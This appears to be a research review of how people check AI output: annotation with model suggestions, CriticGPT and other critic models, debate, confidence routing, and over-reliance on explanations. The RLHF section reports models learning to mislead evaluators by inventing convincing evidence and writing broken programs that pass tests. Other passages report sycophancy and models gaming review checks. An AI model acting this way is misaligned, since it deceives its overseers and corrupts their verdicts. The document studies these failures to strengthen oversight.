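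Entering a number is also one of the easiest corrections to make. Someone who has noticed that 869 belongs to 2019 has probably already seen the right number in the next column. Correcting a caption means finding the wrong detail, working out what the image shows instead and rewriting the sentence. We expect the effort of rejecting a suggestion to have a larger effect there, although nobody in this experiment reviewed captions.

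Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion takes a judge no more work than approving it. Meta's loop for SAM 3 already works like this, since its checks are multiple-choice questions and the corrections are a separate step. But making a correction may require a second look at the suggestion, and judges who skip that step might reject more suggestions that are right.

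### Early errors and bonuses

Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected early impressions to last. With almost 1,400 people on each side, the experiment was large enough to detect a 2-point difference in accuracy between the two correction groups, so any effect of the early suggestions was probably no larger than that.

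A model's track record may still matter. Participants could learn that the early suggestions were wrong only by catching the errors, so those who missed them had no reason to become suspicious. Ten tables may also be too few for trust to build up. Someone who has approved several hundred good captions in a row may well look less closely at the next one.

The bonus had no meaningful effect either. In the formula above, a bonus increases *b* and should make people more willing to do the extra work. But only one person in ten could win the £0.75, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard. Offering a bonus doesn't give people knowledge they lack, such as how companies calculate Scope 2 emissions.

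People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so a supervisor who rechecked only the quickest approvals would have missed many of the errors.

### Do sceptics make better reviewers?

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Some participants answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate, though they made more needless corrections.

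This finding is a correlation, unlike the other three. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in ways the regression doesn't cover, such as how carefully they read. Attitude scores are also missing for 56% of participants, because only 1,230 of the 2,784 had taken the survey. The researchers had planned to use only people from the survey, but just 39% of them came back for the task, so crowdworkers who hadn't taken the survey filled the remaining places.

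People without a score performed about as well as those who liked AI. This may be because ordinary crowdworkers are fairly favourable to AI, which would be a concern for typical annotation projects. But people who return for a second task may also be more conscientious than newcomers, and the data can't rule this out.

Even if the correlation is real, it may not hold when the suggestions are more accurate. Most of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a general tendency to reject was an advantage. Someone who rejects 14 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong suggestions gains 2 points in accuracy on these tables without being any better at telling them apart. If only 10% of the suggestions were wrong, the same habit would lower their accuracy by about 11 points. Sceptics might then be the less accurate reviewers, though they would still accept fewer errors.

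Distrusting a particular AI may also do little to stop people from following it. In a hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of a certain race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time when the bias was severe. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* adds that people who rated the AI as poor still shifted their choices by nearly 50 points in some of these conditions. Choosing between candidates takes judgment, so people may rely on a recommendation more than they would if they could look up the answer in a table.

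### When suggestions improve accuracy

The hiring experiment also included people who received no recommendations, and their choices showed little bias. Beck and colleagues had no such group, so their results show how people handle suggestions under different conditions, but not whether those people would have done better or worse without suggestions.

The answer depends on how good the suggestions are and how good people are without them. Suppose a share *s* of the suggestions is right, reviewers miss a share *u* of the errors and needlessly change a share *o* of the right suggestions. If every justified correction gives the right answer, the final accuracy is

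*s*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)

In a hypothetical example, 90% of the suggestions are right, and reviewers miss a third of the errors and fix the rest. If they also needlessly change 2% of the right suggestions, the result is 94.9% correct. If they change 10%, it is 87.7% correct, which is worse than accepting every suggestion unread. Review lowers accuracy once they change more than about 7%, so when most suggestions are right, needless changes can do more harm than missed errors.

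Getting 94.9% right is an improvement if people get 85% right without help, but not if they get 98% right. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about pre-annotation even if their reviewers behave identically.

The effect of a suggestion probably also depends on what it draws attention to. SAM 3's proposals for videos may have pointed people to objects they would otherwise have overlooked. A suggested number gives the reviewer something to confirm, and a reviewer who checks it against the wrong cell or rule will think it is correct.

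The way quality is measured can also bias results in favour of pre-annotation. Beck and colleagues point out that some studies from 2012 and 2014 judged quality by how well annotators agreed. Two annotators who see the same wrong suggestion may both accept it, which counts as agreement. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of word-class labels (such as noun or verb), which found that errors were more systematic with pre-annotation and more random without it, so a majority vote would remove fewer of the errors made with pre-annotation.

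### Correcting descriptions of videos

Researchers at the University of Florida and two other universities compared four ways of correcting AI descriptions of short videos. In one example from Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, the description says that a person carries bags of books up the stairs, but the person is carrying paper towels. Depending on their group, participants could

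- answer "no"
- mark the words "bags of books"
- replace those words with "paper towels"
- write a new description in their own words

The 136 people in the final analysis received course credit and reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest contained one error, two errors or only errors.

#### Time and quality

Annotators were fastest when they answered yes or no. Compared with that, marking words took about 1.5 standard deviations longer, and replacing words and writing freely each took almost 5 standard deviations longer. The study had no workload questionnaire, so these times are its only measure of effort.

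Free text had the highest average quality score, by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the other three methods did not clearly differ. But in the last quarter of the session, the free-text score fell sharply, to below the scores for marking and replacing words. Annotators also wrote faster by then. Shahriari and colleagues think the annotators were tired or bored and put in less detail.

The quality score isn't a fair way to compare how well people caught errors with each method. A description such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four parts: the person, the action, the object and the place. If the object is wrong and the participant doesn't notice, the score is 0 with the yes-or-no method but 3/4 with the others, because the participant correctly left three parts alone. People who replaced words or wrote freely could also score above 1 by adding accurate details. Part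 of the decline in free-text scores may therefore have happened only because people stopped adding these details.

For the same reason, we can't tell whether people missed more errors when rejecting took more work. Of the four methods, only yes-or-no makes accepting and rejecting equally easy, so comparing missed errors across methods would have tested whether Beck and colleagues' result holds for descriptions. The main analysis also left out descriptions without errors, and so any needless corrections to them.

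#### Training models on the feedback

Shahriari and colleagues then trained two vision-language models on the feedback for 80 of the clips and tested whether the models could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Marked words | 80% | 57% |
| Replaced words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

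More detailed feedback mostly gave better results, but the test set had only ten clips, so the smaller differences mean little. The models' prompt also contained the human feedback, apparently during the test as well as in training. With the yes-or-no method, the prompt included a person's answer of "no". A model could do well by repeating that answer without using the video, so these figures don't show how well the models would check descriptions on their own.

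The researchers also had a language model turn the shorter kinds of feedback into full sentences. For replaced words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, above the result for free text. For yes-or-no answers, it lowered accuracy from 65% to 26%, because the annotators hadn't said what was wrong and the language model had to make it up.

A caption project could therefore begin by asking people for yes-or-no verdicts, which take little effort and make rejecting as easy as accepting, and then have other people correct the rejected captions word by word. The results of the two studies are consistent with this approach, though neither study tested it.

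### Long drafts that rarely contain errors

More than half of the suggestions in the emissions experiment and half of the video descriptions were wrong. Good models make far fewer mistakes, so their reviewers have to stay alert even though they rarely find one.

The reference captions in *PerceptionRubrics*, a test of how well models describe images, are a demanding case because they average 770 words, and the longest has 3,461. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had three models describe each image, then rank and rewrite each other's descriptions for up to two rounds. The researchers discarded the image if the models still disagreed about which caption was best. Otherwise, people did what the paper calls a "lightweight verification" of the chosen caption.

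CaptionQA did the opposite and sent people the cases where the models disagreed. Checking the cases where models agree gives people a chance to catch errors that all the models share, but those errors are likely to look plausible, and the reviewer gets no hint of where to look.

A 770-word caption has about 38 sentences at 20 words each. If 97.1% of them were correct, as in GPT-4o's captions in DOCCI-Critique, the average caption would contain about one wrong sentence. Reading the caption once would take about four minutes at 200 words a minute, and comparing each detail with the image would take much longer. An annotator who approves the caption after a quick read avoids nearly all of that work. The problem is the same as with the emissions tables, except that annotators here have to find an error as well as correct it. The rounds of rewriting should remove some errors, but the remaining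 ones are then rarer and easier to overlook.

In this test, Gemini 3 Pro used the captions to write roughly four essential facts per image, which people then refined. A model that gets any of these facts wrong scores zero for that image. If people miss an error in a caption and it ends up in one of these facts, a model that describes the image correctly would score zero.

Planting known errors among the captions can show how alert reviewers are. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading such items through the whole task, not just the beginning, and adapting the task to the results. If reviewers missed 15 of 50 planted errors, for example, their false acceptance rate on such errors would be about 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Comparing the first half of a session with the second would also show whether attention declines, though with so few errors only a large decline would be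 detectable. As in tests of AI verifiers, the planted errors would have to resemble the ones that models make.

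## Giving human raters model-written critiques: CriticGPT

When reviewers miss an error, it stays in the collection. The harm is greater if their verdicts also train the generator, because the model can learn to make the kinds of errors that reviewers miss.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. People rate the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If a wrong answer looks right to the raters, it gets as high a rating as a right one.

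### When training rewards looking right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with two small open models from 2023. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs, and students had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

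| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

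The models' true accuracy barely changed. For the programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work. In the first row, the error rate rose much more than approval did, so evaluators also rejected more correct answers and ended up doing worse than if they had guessed.

After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before it, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

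However, the conditions made it fairly easy to mislead people. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which take almost 19 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. For the programming model, the training reward imitated human checking by giving full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators also tended to write simple tests, so part of the result followed from the setup. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward does seem to be the cause.

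Later work has mostly studied a related problem, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the updated model responded with admiration. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

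Sycophancy also makes it harder to check an answer by questioning the model. In the experiments for *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to treat a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong. The user can't tell from the model's output alone whether it has given in or found a real mistake. The researchers think RLHF explains this behaviour, but they couldn't examine the models' internals.

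### Faults that a model detects but doesn't state

The main proposed remedy, which predates the experiment by Wen and colleagues, is to have a model write a critique of the output for the human rater to read before deciding. The rater has to judge whether each alleged fault is real, whereas in DOCCI-Critique a second model used the critiques to rewrite captions.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave human raters model-written critiques of summaries that answered a question about a text. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the summary described a medieval kingdom. The critique identified the setting as a video game, since the king turned out to be "Minecraft Steve".

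Reviewers listed as many faults in each summary as they could find, with or without eight critiques from the model to choose from. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults. This could mean they accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

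The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted reviewers. The critiques therefore hardly changed the share of invalid criticisms, but the published averages imply that they raised the number per summary from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

The model could also give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared this ability with its critiques as ways to pick the better of two summaries it had written for the same question. One method used the model's estimate of whether each summary was flawed, and the other used a person's judgment of how serious the faults stated in its critiques were.

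The first method picked better summaries, which suggests that the model detected faults it didn't describe. But it may instead have learned, for example, that summaries in a certain writing style tend to get more criticism, without detecting any particular fault. The gap was about the same for small and large models. It also appeared on a logic puzzle, but reversed on addition and reading comprehension.

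### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that learned to write critiques through RLHF. Most of its training data came from code with planted bugs:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug, then describes it as if they had found it in a review.
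2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.)
3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rate whether each critique mentions the bug, misses other serious problems, invents problems or complains about trivia. They also rate its overall quality.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learns to write critiques that it scores highly.

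The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Without one, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

Since CriticGPT learned from human approval, it could end up writing convincing criticisms of faults that don't exist, which is the kind of problem it was meant to solve. The planted bug helps raters notice when a critique misses a real fault, but it doesn't help them judge whether the critique's other claims are true, so they may have undercounted invented faults.

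CriticGPT made both useful and doubtful comments on one piece of ChatGPT's code. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT noted that a folder with a similar name would also pass. This is a real security flaw, because the function would open files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

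#### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

The more comments a critique contains, the more likely it is to mention a real bug, but also to include an invented one. OpenAI controlled this with a search that doesn't require retraining the critic:

1. CriticGPT has to begin by quoting part of the code, and writes four versions of the comment that follows.
2. The search keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
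3. It forces CriticGPT to quote another part of the code and add a comment, again in four versions for each. It repeats this until there have been four rounds.
4. From all 28 critiques produced along the way, it picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + λ × number of comments

A larger λ favours longer critiques. In an invented example, one critique has two comments and a score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.2. Adding λ for each comment gives totals of 3.2 and 2.7 when λ is 0.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising λ to 0.4 changes the totals to 3.8 and 4.2, which puts the longer one ahead. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

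McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance was best. As with a caption verifier's cutoff, the best balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### People, the critic and both together

The human critics in the comparison were contractors who rated ChatGPT's outputs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. In the teams that combined humans with CriticGPT, contractors started from a CriticGPT critique and could delete, edit or add comments.

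This is how the three compared on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier rater had caught:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did. The researchers think people caught fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

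Other contractors, who didn't know the source of each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. They preferred the teams' critiques to human ones in 60.4%, so pairing a person with CriticGPT didn't clearly make the critiques more popular.

A person working with CriticGPT doesn't catch more bugs than CriticGPT alone, probably because people deleted its comments more often than they added their own. Suppose CriticGPT reviews 100 programs with one bug each, catches 80 of the bugs and invents 60 others. The reviewer deletes 25 of the invented bugs, but also deletes 6 comments about real bugs because they look doubtful, and adds 3 bugs that CriticGPT missed. The final list has 77 real bugs and 35 invented ones. That is slightly fewer real bugs than CriticGPT caught alone, but 69% of the listed bugs are real, up from 57%.

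A shorter critique from CriticGPT alone would also contain fewer invented problems. But at a similar rate of invented and trivial complaints, the critiques by teams of people and CriticGPT covered more of the serious bugs than CriticGPT's own did, so people weren't just deleting complaints at random.

#### Whether critiques lead to better verdicts

A list with more real bugs should help a rater reach the right verdict, but most of these experiments didn't measure whether it does. One experiment came close, using answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases they gave it a substantially lower rating because of that problem. People who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% of them similarly low.

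The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% applies only to answers it had criticised, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT criticised half of the answers, for example, it would have led to a lower rating for 12% of all the answers. Some reviewers may also have believed a fault that CriticGPT had invented.

In the most direct test, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. The critiques, from an early version of the critic, made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and one critique per solution wasn't enough to find the bug. Critiques may therefore be least useful on hard problems, where people most need help, though a stronger critic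 might change this.

### Automated code reviewers in use

CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code. Its successors can search a whole codebase and run programs, and they comment on changes before a team adopts them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such reviewer at OpenAI. Trębacz also worked on CriticGPT. According to ZenML's summary of their work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the system reviews more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside users. Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

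OpenAI accepted that this reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, so that developers would keep reading its comments. According to an OpenAI customer story, engineers at the software company Datadog had ignored earlier AI reviewers because their comments were shallow or too numerous. The story also reports that many of these engineers found OpenAI's reviewer worth reading, though this is weak evidence because OpenAI was writing about its own customer.

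Other figures for how often developers act on comments measure different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a system at the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments. That figure may make the system look better than it is, because marking a comment as resolved doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. At Google, a model suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments, and code authors addressed 7.5% of all comments by applying one of these edits. That figure is little evidence of the quality of automated criticism.

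Developers may also change the code in response to a wrong comment, since someone who over-relies on the reviewer will "fix" an invented bug, and this counts as a success. The share also leaves out every bug the reviewer didn't mention, so a system that comments only on obvious matters could score very well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which automated reviews of AI-written changes focused more on style than on deeper problems. As recently as August 2025, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* reported that little was known about whether developers act on AI comments.

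In a talk, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's code reviewer checks every proposed change within the company and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. But the reviewer and the generator are part of the same model, so the reviewer may repeat the generator's misunderstanding of what the code should do, even though it can run the code. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

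### When the critic accepts the answer's framing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a judge. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model, the judge, read their arguments and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, only the proposer argued. Because the judges were all models, the results don't show how a critic would affect human judges.

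The last two columns below follow from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts by the critics.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Verdicts that accept a wrong answer, no critic | Same, with critic | Critic's false acceptance rate | Critic's false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% | 8.3% | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 27.7% | 18.5% | 51% | 3% |
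| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 16.0% | 8.7% | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 13.5% | 13.5% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 14.9% | 37% | 16% |

The first two columns are shares of all verdicts, not of wrong answers. The critic reduced wrong acceptances in the first three pairings but not in the last two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that, for a critic to help in this way, it has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check its claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established.

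Even a correct objection can be useless if the judge doesn't check it. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

In the three pairings where the critic made a difference, its first statement produced the whole effect, and further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. So a single critique, as in CriticGPT, may be enough.

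These critics missed real faults far more often than they invented false ones. They may differ from CriticGPT partly because it had to produce comments, while they were free to agree. When they invented a bug, they had usually made a mistake while tracing the code step by step. One critic skipped a line that updated a counter and concluded that a correct program would fail. It repeated this argument even after the proposer pointed out the line it had skipped.

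In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where critics endorsed a wrong answer, they had adopted the proposer's view of the problem. The exact figures are uncertain because Claude Opus reviewed the cases and no person checked its labels. In a pilot with mathematics problems, for example, the proposer misread a question about handing out candy to 25 students and arrived at 0 + 1 + … + 24 = 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic without checking whether the question called for that sum.

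The same could happen with captions. Given the caption "a chef slicing a birthday cake", a critic might check the knife and the cake but not whether the man is a chef. Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for tests that could prove the answer wrong, and having the judge compare the proposer's view of the problem with the critic's before deciding. For this caption, the critic would have to identify what in the picture shows that the man is a chef, and a human reviewer could then look for an apron or a kitchen.

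## Whether people over-trust a model's account of its own answer

A model's account of its own answer usually gives raters reasons to believe the answer, whereas a critic such as CriticGPT gives them reasons to doubt it. Raters have to decide how much to trust the reasons the model gives for its own answer.

Suppose a model captions a photograph "a kitchen with a clock on the wall", but there is no clock. Its account of that caption might be an explanation ("the round object above the door is a clock"), a confidence score ("90% sure") or the verdict of a self-check ("checked"). The reader can use the explanation to find the part of the photograph to check. With only a score or a verdict, the reader has to trust it or do the checking again.

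Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several of these forms separately in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They also used the AI's confidence to decide which items people should check.

### Combining human and AI ratings by confidence

In the experiments, crowdworkers who could search the web judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers counted as the truth.

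The AI verifier was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The AI's rating was the most common verdict among the remaining outputs, and its confidence was the share of those outputs that gave that verdict.

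The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the crowdworkers' majority vote on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. In general,

combined accuracy = AI accuracy + *w*(*h* − *m*)

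where *w* is the share of items that go to people, *h* is the accuracy of people on those items and *m* is the AI's accuracy on them. Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points.

The rule can't catch the AI's confident errors. The published figures imply that the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, about 111 among the 280 sentences that people rated and the other 125 among those that only the AI checked. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences.

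Follow-up work on other tasks found smaller gains or none. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining the ratings improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models, unsafe plans and factual questions. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the routing rule that turned out best for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

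People could have improved on the model's accuracy. The human majority was right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect routing rule would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But it was hard to know which items those were. The models' stated confidence was only a moderate guide, with an AUROC of 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini (50% is no better than guessing).

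### Which parts of an account mislead people

Jain and colleagues also showed raters different parts of the AI's output. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The results below are for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% follows from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
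|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters without help were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were wrong on about 55%. Only the increase is over-reliance, because the raters without help never saw the AI's verdicts. It happened despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

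Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because the gains on one group of sentences slightly outweighed the losses on the other. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the full output helped a little. With a more accurate AI, the overall result would probably look even better, because fewer sentences would fall in the group where the output does harm.

Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the search may find useful sources even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The result needs confirmation. The overall gain had a *p*-value of 0.023, but there were nine kinds of help to compare. If the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in five.

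For a caption, the equivalent might be a close-up of the part of the image each claim describes, without a verdict. The participants in this experiment did not check images, however. A close-up is also useful only if it shows the right part of the image, which even good models often fail to find.

#### Confidence scores and bonuses

Some groups of raters saw the AI's confidence, which was at most 62% for these sentences and described as "low". When the AI was wrong, they still did significantly worse than raters without help, whether the score came with the full output or only with the verdict. The drop for the full output was slightly smaller with the score than without it, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

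A score of 60% is also hard for raters to use. It means the AI's verdict is more likely right than wrong, which is a reason to follow it. But raters are right about 67% of the time on such sentences, and they would have to know this to see that they should trust their own judgment instead.

Paying for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either. Raters were offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right, a much larger incentive than the one in the emissions experiment. Without help, raters offered the bonus did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). But those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on these sentences than those who didn't.

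#### Practice

Quotations no longer made a clear difference in a later round with the same pool of raters. Raters without help were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, probably because they had more practice. Showing raters the full output with confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This also affects the study's best result. When raters with quotations handled the low-confidence sentences, combined accuracy was 91.3%, versus 89.3% with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, while anyone who had taken part before could join the round with quotations. In the last round, combined accuracy with unaided raters was 90.3%, so much of the 2-point gain may come from practice. Quotations improved raters' accuracy by 6 points over a baseline measured at the same time, which would add about 0.9 points to combined accuracy when applied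 to 15% of the sentences.

### Help that leads to fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. In one condition, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers were in random order and had no confidence scores, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's first choice. In another condition, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

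| | Majority vote, no help | Majority vote, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (three possible answers) | 36.7% right | 20.6% right |
| Questions Gemini got wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% right | 21.8% right |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points on the questions that the models got right, but overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. Sonnet's help did reduce the share of items on which people could correct the model's answer, from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect routing rule would reach only about 72% accuracy instead of 78%.

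Seeing three answers didn't help raters much when the one the model ranked first was wrong. If one of the other two was right, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time in a test about lying and 16% in a test about emotional intelligence. They didn't know which answer the model ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have been the most convincing of the three.

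Gemini's version was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in a test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the smaller questions. So raters mostly reviewed its drafts, as they would with pre-annotation.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so their mistakes may have differed between the two settings. The result is still worrying for oversight, because the human majority correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

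### Do explanations persuade people regardless of correctness?

The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind could look for their own evidence, but the participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) had little to go on except the explanation. They were 125 high school graduates, recruited to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They knew the basics of these subjects, but most of the problems were too hard for them to solve.

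Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each. One saw only the answers, and another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. A third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards to argue for the answer, and the fifth saw explanations from that model that argued both for and against it.

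| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted far more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. They also distinguished right from wrong answers as well as the group that saw arguments for and against. These results for traces don't fit the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers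 from wrong ones.

The one-sided argument fits the conclusion slightly better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, though acceptance of right answers rose more, by 13.6 points.

The study's own measure of false trust also contradicts the claim that explanations increase it:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

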